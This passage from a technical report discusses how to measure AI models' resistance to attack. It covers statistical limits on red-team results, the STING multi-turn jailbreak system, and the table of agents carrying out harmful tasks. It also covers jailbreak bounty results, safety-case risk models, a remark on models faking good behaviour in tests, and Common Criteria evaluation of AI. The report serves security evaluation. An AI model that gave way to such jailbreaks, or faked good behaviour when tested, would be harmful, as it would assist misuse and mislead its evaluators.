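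On records of real sessions with coding agents, Li and colleagues' limit was tighter than an ordinary Good–Turing limit that did not account for early stopping. Their method assumes that test sessions are independent draws from the tasks users will bring after release. It can correct for a different mix of tasks, but only if the developer knows how the mix differs. The method suits accidents, such as an agent deleting a database, because a developer can collect typical tasks from past users, but it is less suitable for attacks.

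### Why attackers do not fit the calculation

An applicant who wants an interview will look for a hidden line that works rather than pick one at random from the tester's collection. That line may use a technique the tester never tried, and failed attempts with other techniques put no upper limit on how often it will succeed.

Attackers also choose where to attack. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts in each of 100 scenarios and all 1,000 fail. The limit on the average success rate is 0.3%, but the limit for any single scenario, from its ten attempts, is about 26%. If one scenario had a success rate of 20%, all ten attempts would still fail about 11% of the time. An attacker who concentrated on that scenario would have even odds of succeeding within about three attempts. Real rates vary widely. For example, one model in *State of Jailbreaks* resisted biological misuse requests far longer than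 other harmful requests.

Attempts may not be independent either. If the 1,000 attempts are 50 different attacks, each in 20 nearly identical wordings, the tester learns little more than from 50 attempts, and the upper limit on the success rate is closer to 6% than to 0.3%. A real attacker also adapts, so the 500th attempt may be far more likely to succeed than the first.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) deals with part of this problem by measuring how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer, instead of only whether it did. The better of two methods used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 further queries, and was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That is a good result for such a small sample, but a tenfold error can greatly change the estimated risk. An attacker with 1,000 attempts succeeds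 about 10% of the time if each has a 0.01% chance, and 63% of the time if each has a 0.1% chance. The forecast also assumes that the later queries come from the same source as the test queries.

Repeated rounds of testing and repair can remove every weakness, but only under strict conditions. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) assume that every repair works, that no later update undoes it, and that each round has at least probability ε of finding each remaining weakness. With *N* weaknesses at the start, the chance that any remain after *t* rounds is at most *N*(1 − ε)<sup>*t*</sup>. If there are 1,000 weaknesses and each round has a 1% chance of finding each one, the developer can be 95% sure of having removed them all after about 1,000 rounds.

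In practice, nobody knows *N* or ε, and further training can undo earlier repairs. New features, such as the ability to read longer conversations, also make new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the set of possible attacks keeps growing, the developer may eventually stop each attack and yet at every moment there is another that works.

### How long a target holds out

Testers can use survival curves to include scenarios that they have not broken by the end of a test. Medical researchers use these curves for a similar problem, when a study ends while some patients are still alive. The researchers know only that these patients lived at least that long, and the curves let them include the patients without guessing when each patient will die.

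Suppose a team tests 100 scenarios and its first strategy breaks 20. The team then runs out of time for ten of the others, and its second strategy breaks seven of the remaining 70. The estimated share of scenarios that survive is 80% after the first strategy and 80% × 90% = 72% after the second. The ten dropped scenarios are included in the first strategy's results but not the second's. This is fair if the team dropped them for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. If it dropped them because they were hard to break, the estimate makes the target look weaker than it is.

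*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) used survival curves to study agents with tools. Its system, STING, splits a harmful task into steps and pursues it over a conversation, adapting when the agent refuses. STING tried up to ten strategies, of up to ten turns apiece, on each of 176 task descriptions written from 44 underlying tasks. It stopped when a strategy completed all its steps. Because it tried all ten strategies on every task that stayed unbroken, the curve here is the share of tasks still unbroken after each strategy.

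The first three columns of figures show how much of the harmful task the agent carried out, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows the share of task descriptions that STING broke.

| Target | One direct request | Up to 5 strategies | Up to 10 strategies | Broken within 10 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35 | 68 | 73 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 57 | 62 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46 | 48 | 51 | 60% |
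| GPT-5.1 | 24 | 30 | 34 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 28 | 32 | 29% |

All these models date from 2025, so the ranking is of little use to a buyer today. The effect of the number of attempts is more important. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half as often with a single request as with ten strategies, and the success rate against every model was still rising between the fifth strategy and the tenth. An eleventh strategy might have worked on some of the 71% of task descriptions where all ten failed against Claude.

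Two targets can end with the same success rate even if one broke much sooner. Talokar and colleagues therefore add up the cumulative share of tasks broken after each of the ten strategies. If half the tasks break at the first strategy and no more break later, the total is 5. If the same half break only at the tenth, the total is 0.5.

A survival curve that levels off can mean that the remaining tasks are secure or that the attacker has no new kinds of attack to try. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all of STING's strategies, so ten failures may reflect the same gap in that model's attacks. An attack can also fail because the target isn't capable of carrying it out. Qwen3-Next was harder to break in Telugu than in English, apparently because it often used its tools badly in Telugu. A more capable version with the same safeguards could carry out the attack.

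### Hours of effort as evidence

A count of attempts gives a careless prompt the same weight as a week of expert work. Kaur's method can give the expert work more weight. Suppose a skilled team breaks 90% of weak targets and 10% of strong ones. If the team cannot break a target, the odds that the target is strong rise ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate was 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the team also breaks 90% of strong targets, being unable to break one is no evidence of whether it is weak or strong. These percentages are invented, and few teams have the records needed to estimate real ones.

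Anthropic ran the best-documented large test of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme for filters that check the input and output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak that would extract detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each report. About 183 of the 405 people invited took an active part, and they submitted 113 reports. No reported jailbreak got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave.

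Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at about 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They worked from usage logs and adjusted the figures to match the hours participants reported, which may have made the total too high.

The thousands of hours of testing average only about 26 per active participant. The 3/*n* rule also applies to people. If none of 183 participants succeeds, up to 1.6% of similar people might still succeed with similar effort. If success is equally likely in every hour, the result is compatible with one success for every 1,600 hours of work. Whoever finds a universal jailbreak can publish it, so one success could be enough for everybody else to use it.

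The bounty's result applies to a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which few customers would tolerate. Anthropic later built filters that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the bounty participants did not attack them.

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced this to a software error that released up to 128 tokens of a reply after the filter had flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues reasonably do not treat this as a failure of the filter, but it would count as a failure in a penetration test of the whole system, because an attacker can use the released text whichever component failed. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading, for instance with long answers that scored points without giving much help, so the filter may have worked better than the scores suggest.

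The time testers take to break a system is a more useful figure than the number of hours they spend without breaking it. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The first jailbreak needed only a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new attack. Two single tests could differ partly through luck, but if the models were equally hard to break and success were equally likely in every minute, a gap of at least 40-fold would occur only about 5% of the time.

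The times measure how long experts took. They are not evidence that the answers were accurate or that a novice could use them, and the AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a failure by its team to find one would be more surprising and better evidence of robustness than the same failure by people without that record.

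*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports finding no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that would cost an attacker less than an estimated $14,000. A system's owner can compare that figure with what an attacker would gain. The figure is a minimum only for the attacks FAR.AI ran, and someone else may know a cheaper one. It also leaves out narrower jailbreaks, such as the disputed one of Fable 5.

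### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

A developer who knows that a jailbreak takes 50 hours still has to decide whether that is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might argue that it is. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical AI assistant and novices who want to cause large-scale harm.

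First, experts write a set of requests that such a novice would need to make. Paid testers then try to get the assistant to answer them. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent getting past the safeguards. Testers who break the rules keep their accounts, but the developer adds to their hours the time they would have lost to a ban, which a second team measures separately. Finally, the developer combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the hours tested.

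The next step converts lost time into risk. Let *a* be the expected number of attempts to cause harm each year, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) their chance of success after time *t*. The expected damage per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the assistant and its safeguards. The difference is the risk the assistant adds. Safeguards reduce this risk by using up the attacker's time, so each level of progress takes longer to reach.

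Suppose there are 100 attempts a year and every attacker gives up after ten weeks. Without the assistant, 1% succeed. With an unprotected assistant, 2% would succeed within four weeks and 5% within ten. If the safeguards delay an attacker by six weeks, only four weeks of useful work remain, and 2% succeed. The assistant then adds one successful attack a year, compared with four if it had no safeguards. If the testers overestimated the delay and it is really two weeks, the attacker has eight useful weeks and the added risk may be nearly three times as high.

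In an example from Clymer and colleagues, testers keep looking for jailbreaks while the assistant is in use, rather than relying on a single test before release. The developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk approaches the agreed limit. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless, but the risk took three months to pass the limit because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. A month would be too slow for harm that attackers could carry out in a few days, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open.

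The weakest part of the argument is the model that converts the hours a jailbreak takes into a number of attacks. Testers can measure the hours, but nobody has good data on how many people will attempt a catastrophe, how long they will persist or how often they will succeed. Experts have to estimate these numbers. Expert assessment is also the only evidence offered that the requests are representative and that the model's assumptions are cautious. Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and accept that some of the assumptions are false. They argue that developers can make every assumption cautious, but without data it is hard to know how cautious the assumptions need to be.

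Some assumptions look optimistic. The simulation assumes that a public jailbreak does not increase the number of attempts, but it might well attract people who would never have found one themselves. The argument that the assistant behaves the same in tests as in use relies partly on a judgement that models could not reliably fake good behaviour throughout safety testing. That judgement concerned the models of early 2025, so a developer would have to justify it again for each new model.

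A test in which nobody succeeds also provides no data for the most important part of the curve, which covers long attempts. Clymer and colleagues count only projects of more than two weeks as attempts to cause large-scale harm. Active participants in Anthropic's bounty programme averaged about 26 hours each, so a developer who used results like these would have to guess what a person could achieve with several more weeks.

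## Vulnerability analysis in the Common Criteria and its adaptation to AI

A safety case like Clymer and colleagues' needs estimates of how many people will attack a system and how long they will keep trying. The Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products (ISO/IEC 15408), requires neither. The developer decides in advance how strong an attacker the product must withstand, and a laboratory then looks for attacks within that attacker's means. Developers use the scheme for smart cards, network equipment and databases, and several groups are trying to extend it to AI.

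### From a claim to a certificate

An evaluation starts with a security target, a document in which the developer defines the product, lists the threats it must counter, states assumptions about its surroundings and chooses how thorough the examination should be. Anyone who wants comparable claims from many developers can write a protection profile, a template for the security targets of a class of products.

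The developer then gives the laboratory the product, its user guidance and some design evidence. The laboratory checks the evidence, runs its own tests and reports to a certification body, which decides whether to issue a certificate. *Certification Report MindSpore 1.2* (Brown, Slegers and Ton, 2022) describes the Dutch version of this process. The laboratories are commercial companies that need accreditation and a licence. The certifier at the time was also a company, TÜV Rheinland Nederland, which worked with the Ministry of the Interior. The developer may sponsor the evaluation of its own product, so buyers depend on the certifier's supervision to keep the laboratory honest. The full test report is confidential, and buyers see only a summary.

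Most developers choose a ready-made package of requirements called an evaluation assurance level (EAL), from EAL1 to EAL7. Countries that have signed the international recognition agreement generally accept each other's certificates only up to EAL2, unless the evaluation followed a protection profile they developed together.

### Five levels of vulnerability analysis

The requirement closest to a penetration test is AVA_VAN, which has five levels. The Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) sets out the laboratory's work at each level. ISO's *Requirements and methodology for IT security evaluation* (2026) is a newer edition of this method, and ISO's *Security assurance components* (2026) is a newer edition of the part that defines AVA_VAN, so laboratories have to check which edition their scheme applies. In the 2022 edition, the levels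 are:

| Level | Attacker the product must withstand | Attacker who could exploit what remains | Laboratory's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | Enhanced-Basic | Survey of public sources |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | Enhanced-Basic | Unstructured |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | Moderate | Focused |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | High | Methodical |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | Beyond High | Methodical |

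The third column concerns residual vulnerabilities, which are known weaknesses that only an attacker stronger than the assumed one could exploit. A product can have them and still be certified.

At every level, the laboratory searches public sources for known weaknesses and then runs penetration tests. For the two lowest levels, its staff should know what appears on security mailing lists and in regular bulletins about flaws, but they need not know particular conference papers or university theses. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, the search includes such papers and theses. FMV, the defence agency that runs Sweden's certification scheme, requires evaluators to report which vulnerability databases they searched. They should also report their search terms and their criteria for dismissing results, so that the certifier can judge the quality of the search.

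The levels also differ in how much of the design the laboratory sees, according to ETSI's *Vulnerability Assessment extension for TVRA* (2025). At AVA_VAN.1, the laboratory gets only the security target, the guidance and the product. AVA_VAN.2 adds the interface specification, the design and the security architecture. At AVA_VAN.3, the laboratory also gets a selection of the implementation, which for software means source code. At the two highest levels, it gets the whole implementation.

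In an unstructured analysis, evaluators look for generic kinds of weakness and draw on their experience of similar products. In a focused analysis, they investigate areas of concern, which are parts of the design that look risky although nobody yet knows of an attack, such as an unnecessarily complicated interface. Evaluators decide where to look as they go, so they may not be able to describe their approach until afterwards.

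The evaluators plan a methodical analysis before they begin, stating which evidence they will examine, how they will examine it and what kinds of attack they will consider. They have to use all the design evidence. In an evaluation of the recruiter's CV-reading system, a focused analysis might begin when an evaluator noticed that the code pastes each CV next to the system's instructions. In a methodical analysis, the evaluator would list every place where outside text enters the system and consider possible attacks through each.

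ETSI maps the AVA_VAN levels to the assurance levels in the EU's Cybersecurity Act. AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 correspond to "substantial", which concerns attackers with limited skills and resources. The other three correspond to "high", so a buyer who sees only "high" cannot tell whether the evaluation assumed an Enhanced-Basic attacker or one up to two levels stronger.

### Scoring an attack

The terms Basic, Moderate and so on are bands of attack potential, a score for the effort an attack needs. The laboratory adds up points for five factors:

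| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; two months 7; three months 10; then 13, 15 and 17 for four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack is impossible in practice |
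| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. A proficient person knows how products of this type behave, while an expert can also devise new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies only when an attack needs expertise in quite different fields, such as cryptography and the physical manipulation of chips. The developer shares restricted knowledge with partners under a confidentiality agreement, keeps sensitive knowledge within particular teams, and limits critical knowledge to a few individuals.

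The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many copies the attack uses up. Easy access means less than a day and fewer than ten copies, moderate access means less than a month and fewer than 100 copies, and access is difficult if the attack exceeds either of the moderate limits. There is no window if, for example, an attack on a key takes two weeks and the system changes the key every week. Standard equipment includes ordinary downloads and simple scripts. Specialised equipment takes some effort to obtain, such as hundreds of linked PCs, and bespoke equipment may have to be built for the attack.

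The total determines which AVA_VAN levels the product can meet if the attack works:

| Total | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can still meet | Levels it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | All five |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | AVA_VAN.3 to 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five | None |

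The laboratory first lists possible attacks and scores them on paper, then runs penetration tests where it needs to confirm or disprove the analysis. It does not always have to complete an attack. If an experiment reveals part of a secret key, for instance, the evaluators may estimate the effort of finding the rest, provided a real attacker could clearly find it.

A product fails the evaluation if even one attack within the assumed attacker's means succeeds, no matter how many others the product resisted. In the method's example, a developer claims AVA_VAN.5 for a product that an attack with 21 points can break. An attack could reach that total if it took an expert (6) a month (4) and needed sensitive design information (7), moderate access (4) and standard equipment (0). The product fails AVA_VAN.5 but could still meet AVA_VAN.4.

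Evaluators have a lot of discretion. They may choose a value between two entries when a case falls near a boundary, and they have to consider whether weaknesses that look hard to exploit separately become easier to exploit in combination. The Common Criteria method describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and allows certification bodies to adjust them for particular technologies. It gives no data to show that two months of work, sensitive design information and bespoke equipment are equally serious obstacles, although all three score 7. The method's advantage is that evaluators have to write down their assumptions about the attacker, so a certifier can dispute a particular value.

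Motivation has no row in the table. A developer considers it earlier, when deciding which attackers the product is likely to face.

### Guessing a pass number

The method includes one worked example, in which an attacker tries to guess another user's pass number at a computer terminal. There are no effective controls on who uses the terminals or for how long. Users choose a pass number of four to six digits, with no repeated digit and no run such as 7654.

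The evaluator assumes the worst case, a four-digit number. With no repeated digits, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities. Excluding the seven rising runs and seven falling runs leaves 5,026. An attacker will need half that many guesses on average, or 2,513.

After six wrong guesses, the terminal locks for an hour. But the count of wrong guesses resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes without triggering the lock. At that rate, 2,513 guesses take about 42 hours.

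A layman could carry out this attack within a week, using standard equipment and no inside knowledge. The method gives it a total of 1 point, which is described as below Basic and therefore unrated, although Basic starts at 0 in the method's own table. The total is also debatable. Access is assumed to be "easy", which would add 1 point and make the total 2. But 42 hours at a terminal is more than the single day that "easy" allows, and moderate access would make the total 5. The product fails at every level with any of these totals, because they are all in the lowest band.

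In other cases the same judgement would decide the result. If every user had to choose six digits, there would be 151,190 possible numbers, and guessing one would take about 52 days on average, which scores 7 for time. If access to the terminal is unlimited and nobody will notice the attacker, the total stays at 7 and the product still fails every level. If the evaluator decides that somebody might notice a stranger at a terminal for 52 days, access counts as difficult and adds 10 points. This raises the total to 17, and the attack no longer prevents the product from meeting AVA_VAN.3.

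### Why scores fall

An attack's score reflects the effort needed to carry it out at the time of the evaluation. ETSI warns that attackers refine and share their methods, so a product that at first resists attackers with High potential may later resist only those with Basic potential. If the expert in the 21-point example published the design information and a script that runs the attack in an afternoon, a layman could repeat the attack, and it would then score very few points.

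AI may lower scores in the same way, even for products that contain no AI. At the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome in the autumn of 2026, a panel discussed how AI is changing evaluation, including how attack potential is calculated, according to ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*. If an AI system let a proficient person do the expert's month of work in a day, the 21-point attack would score 14. An unchanged product that had passed at AVA_VAN.4 would then fail at that level.

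### What the MindSpore certificate covers

At least one AI product has a Common Criteria certificate. Version 1.2 of MindSpore, Huawei's open-source software for building and running deep learning models, received its certificate in April 2022. The certificate is valid until April 4, 2027, according to sec-certs' *Huawei MindSpore 1.2*. MindSpore's own announcement called the product the "World's First Trustworthy AI Framework Certified with CC EAL2+".

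Brown and colleagues describe an evaluation of two MindSpore functions, both for models that classify images. This is much narrower than an examination of AI models built with MindSpore, which that headline might suggest. One function makes adversarial samples, which are images with small changes that cause a model to misclassify them. The other hardens a model by training it on such images. The evaluation excluded training an ordinary model and running a trained model on new images, although those are the main reasons to use MindSpore.

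Huawei's *MindSpore 1.2 Security Target* (2022) lists a single threat, an attacker who alters an image so that it looks the same to a person but fools the model. It assumes that the computers running MindSpore are secure and that the training data are trustworthy, so it excludes attacks that tamper with the training data (data poisoning). MindSpore also has tools for protecting the privacy of training data and for fuzzing models by neuron coverage, but the security requirements do not mention them. According to the security target, the evaluation concerns the hardening method in general, "not the individual models themselves".

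The standard's catalogue had no requirements for this kind of function, so Huawei wrote its own. Each specifies a published attack or defence, a model, a set of images and the accuracy the model must reach. The table shows two cases that use the same kind of attack.

| Model and images | Accuracy before attack | Under attack, unhardened | Under attack, hardened | Pass mark when hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
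| LeNet5, handwritten digits | 98.7% | 11.5% | 93.9% | 75.1% |
| ResNet50, small photographs | 94.9% | 0% | 43.6% | 34.8% |

Hardening works well on handwritten digits. On the photographs it is much better than no hardening, but the hardened model still misclassifies more than half of the altered images, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs falls from 94.9% to 83.5%.

The pass mark is always 80% of the accuracy that Huawei measured. The requirement tests whether MindSpore performs roughly as Huawei says, not whether the result is good enough for any particular use. A model that misclassified 65% of the altered photographs would pass that part of the test. The Common Criteria allow this because the developer decides what to claim, but a buyer has to read the security target to find out how modest the claim is.

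The evaluators repeated all of Huawei's tests and attacked hardened models with adversarial samples from other software. They tested for six weeks and found no exploitable vulnerabilities. EAL2 includes AVA_VAN.2, so they were looking for attacks that needed only Basic attack potential. Brown and colleagues advise customers to decide how long to rely on the result before asking for a reassessment, because attack methods will develop.

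The certificate accurately states what it covers. It gives a customer some evidence that MindSpore's hardening function works as described, but none that a product made with MindSpore is secure.

### An attack potential table for deep learning

Laboratories will need better guidance to evaluate AI products regularly. The British Standards Institution invited comments on *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, which proposes a new standard, ISO/IEC 25959. The initial scope was image recognition, for uses such as face recognition, self-driving cars and video surveillance.

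The argument begins with the search of public sources. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers published about 2,750 papers with "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 that had "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. Another 613 titles mentioned poisoning attacks and 568 mentioned deep learning privacy. At 15 minutes per paper, an evaluator would need about 17 working weeks to read the papers on adversarial attacks, nearly three times as long as all the testing of MindSpore took.

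The comparison with buffer overflows somewhat exaggerates the difference. Buffer overflows are an old subject, and people usually report new ones in vulnerability databases instead of academic papers. Many of the 2,750 papers probably describe variants of the same few attacks. At the two lowest levels, the 2022 method also does not require evaluators to know conference papers. But most attacks on deep learning appear in research papers, so an evaluator who ignored those papers would probably miss the attacks that matter.

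BSI's proposal would let evaluators use attack potential to set aside papers whose attacks need a stronger attacker than the product is claimed to withstand. Evaluators cannot easily do this now because the general table contains nothing specific to deep learning. For example, an evaluator who reads that an attack needs 10,000 queries and a week on a GPU has to guess how many points to assign.

The new table would keep the five factors but define them in terms that deep learning researchers use: whether the attacker can see inside the model, how much GPU time and how many queries the attack needs, and how noticeable the altered image is. Smart card specialists have already adapted the table to their products in this way.

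The proposal gives an example for each of three levels of risk:

- **Low.** For image recognition in a personal app that is not critical to security, the laboratory would consider only attackers who know little about the product or about deep learning. It would leave out attacks that involve training a model.
- **Significant.** For an automated checkout that recognises groceries, it would concentrate on physical attacks that researchers have shown to work in the real world, such as a sticker that makes an expensive item register as a cheap one. Attacks that only work by changing pixels in a file would matter less.
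- **High.** For a self-driving car, it would assume an attacker who knows everything about the model, including its training data and its defences. It would also adapt promising digital attacks to work from different camera angles and in different light.

These choices seem sensible for images, but the first could quickly become outdated. An attack that involves training a model needs an expert only until somebody publishes the finished result. The Common Criteria method acknowledges that people sometimes create and freely distribute attack tools that need little expertise.

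The proposal also argues that four bands of attack potential do not fit laws such as the Cybersecurity Act, which has three levels of assurance. ETSI's mapping already provides one way to match the bands to the levels for products in general.

ISO approved the project in 2025 with the support of eight national standards bodies, and eight editors from China, South Korea, Japan and the United States now lead it. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), a talk abstract for the Rome conference, describes a team still working out realistic attack scenarios. The work has grown beyond image recognition to include threats to large language models and agents. The team may later start projects to test its scores on a model product. Until then, the points will rest on expert judgement, as they do in the general table, and it remains unclear how they would apply to attacks on language models.

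### Guidance for evaluators and a draft European standard

A second ISO project, ISO/IEC 26160, covers the rest of the evaluation. According to ISO, it will explain how the existing assurance requirements and the laboratory's individual tasks apply to AI. The working group is also considering a class of security requirements specific to AI, so that future developers need not invent their own as Huawei did. In June 2026 the group had only a draft, and national bodies had nothing to vote on yet.

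A European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282), is closer to completion. It supports the cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Europe's standards bodies circulated the draft for comment in May 2026 and planned to publish the final version in January 2027. If the European Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

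The draft covers five problems: poisoned training data, poisoned third-party components, inputs that cause a model to make mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For each one, it describes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. A chapter on testing covers red-team exercises, assumptions about what the attacker knows, events that should trigger a new test, and criteria for passing. The section on threats specific to generative AI, including language models, is about one page long.

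prEN 18282 serves a different purpose from AVA_VAN. It is a set of requirements for the provider of an AI system, while AVA_VAN governs an independent laboratory's search for a successful attack. Providers may replace a measure that they cannot reasonably achieve with another, as long as they justify the choice in their documentation. The draft offers no guarantee against every possible attack and aims for resilience appropriate to the circumstances. That flexibility is probably unavoidable when the techniques are still changing, but two providers could follow the same standard and withstand very different attackers.

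### Testing the parts around the model

Two proposals at the Rome conference would let laboratories start without waiting for new methods of attacking models. *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026), presented on October 1 by Ilyes Azouani of the French laboratory CLR Labs, describes a modular protection profile for systems that use machine learning. Azouani's team proposes ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing, aimed at the AI-specific assets that prEN 18282 defines, whereas most current work tries to exploit the model itself.

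A laboratory could, for example, try to steal a model's weights from a badly configured server or use a weak password to alter the training data. Evaluators already have the skills and tools for such tests, and they can score the results with the existing table. The tests also matter for attacks on the model because an intruder who copies the weights gains white-box access to it. But a job applicant who hides a line in a CV can attack the system without breaking into anything. A laboratory would examine that attack only if the profile treated the system's decisions as an asset and CVs as a way to attack them.

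A Common Criteria evaluation assumes that the same input will produce the same output, which a language model does not guarantee. Seth Nielson of the company Crimson Vista set out two responses in ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026). In the long term, protection profiles could include requirements for guardrails on variable outputs. For now, Nielson's team proposes to seek certificates at EAL2 by treating the model as an untrusted component that plays no part in enforcing security. Conventional code, which the team calls a mediator, would stand between the model and anything that needs protection.

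For an email assistant, the mediator might allow payments only to suppliers on a fixed list, and a laboratory could test that rule like any other code. As with MindSpore, the certificate would not cover how well the model itself behaves.

The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, also had a proposal for evaluating products that contain AI on the programme, according to ICCC (2026).

A mediator can enforce only rules that a developer can write as code. It could stop the recruiter's system from emailing candidates' addresses to a stranger, but it couldn't detect whether a candidate got an interview because of their experience or because of a hidden line in their CV.

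## Comparing language model tests with Common Criteria evaluation

A laboratory can already test a mediator that limits an email assistant's payments, because the mediator is ordinary code. When security depends on the model itself, as when the recruiter's system scores a CV, evidence of security has to come from attacks on the model. The table compares the best current tests of this kind with a Common Criteria evaluation.

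| What a buyer needs | Common Criteria evaluation | Best language model tests | Do the tests meet the demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated security claim | A published security target | A threat model, usually without a measurable limit | They could |
| A fixed target | One version in one configuration | A recorded version of a product that keeps changing | During a short test, but not afterwards |
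| Design evidence | Guidance at the lowest level, all the source code at the highest | Safeguard policies, the model's reasoning, and the stage that blocked an attack | Yes for the safeguards; nothing corresponds for the model |
| A planned analysis | Required at AVA_VAN.4 and 5 | Lists of attacks and written procedures | They could for the surrounding software |
| An assumed attacker strength | One of four bands | A number of attempts, hours or dollars | They could |
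| Repeatability | Other evaluators should reach the same conclusion | Success rates that depend on the scorer and on chance | Partly |
| An independent tester | A licensed laboratory that a certifier supervises | Government institutes and hired firms, with no certifier | They could |
| A rule for residual vulnerabilities | The product fails if the assumed attacker could exploit a weakness | The developer decides what to fix | Nothing corresponds |

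### Claims and targets

Before a Common Criteria evaluation, the developer writes down what the product must withstand, and the laboratory then tests that claim. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the threat model in a system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the two main cyber risks are that a malicious user might use the model to attack hardened critical systems and that the model might attack something without authorisation. One of the card's scenarios is an intrusion into international finance that does billions of dollars of damage.

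The harms are clear, but OpenAI does not quantify the effort its safeguards should withstand. It wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to find a universal jailbreak, and almost any test result would fit that description. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. A laboratory could test a more specific claim, for example that an expert with public knowledge and an ordinary account will need more than a month to find a universal jailbreak.

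FAR.AI's minimal standard is closer to a protection profile, since it applies the same requirement to every developer. The standard, defined in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), requires a model to resist combinations of common, publicly known jailbreak techniques on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail. The standard leaves out adaptive attacks for now, so passing it is more like passing the survey of public sources at AVA_VAN.1 than passing a deeper analysis.

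Testers can record a model's version, but a hosted product may still treat users of that version differently. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. A tester who triggers the monitors may therefore face a stricter configuration in later tests. Some published figures also describe only part of the product. The system card's tables of refused jailbreaks, for example, cover the model without its production filters. Testers can address both problems by reporting the configuration behind each result, but the developer can still change the product soon afterwards.

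### Evidence, planning and repeatability

Testers of language models sometimes see more than a laboratory does at the lower AVA_VAN levels. OpenAI's own testers could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. Four outside firms had less access but learned which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt.

Planning is less developed. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) documents a whole test, from the choice of requests to the final grades, and applies it to eight open-weight systems across eleven hazard categories. It sends each request with and without a jailbreak to show the jailbreak's effect. But it is a plan for carrying out attacks, whereas evaluators doing a methodical Common Criteria analysis start from the design and work out what could go wrong in each part. Covering many techniques cannot replace this analysis, because a list of techniques doesn't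 identify which parts of the target testers should examine.

Developers usually describe attackers in words, such as a novice working with a known pathogen. But OpenAI also reports one result by the attacker's budget of *n* attempts, where the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This measure is closer to the Common Criteria than an average success rate is, since an attacker needs only one success. Timm and colleagues measure the budget in money. With their toolkit, finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A security claim could use either measure.

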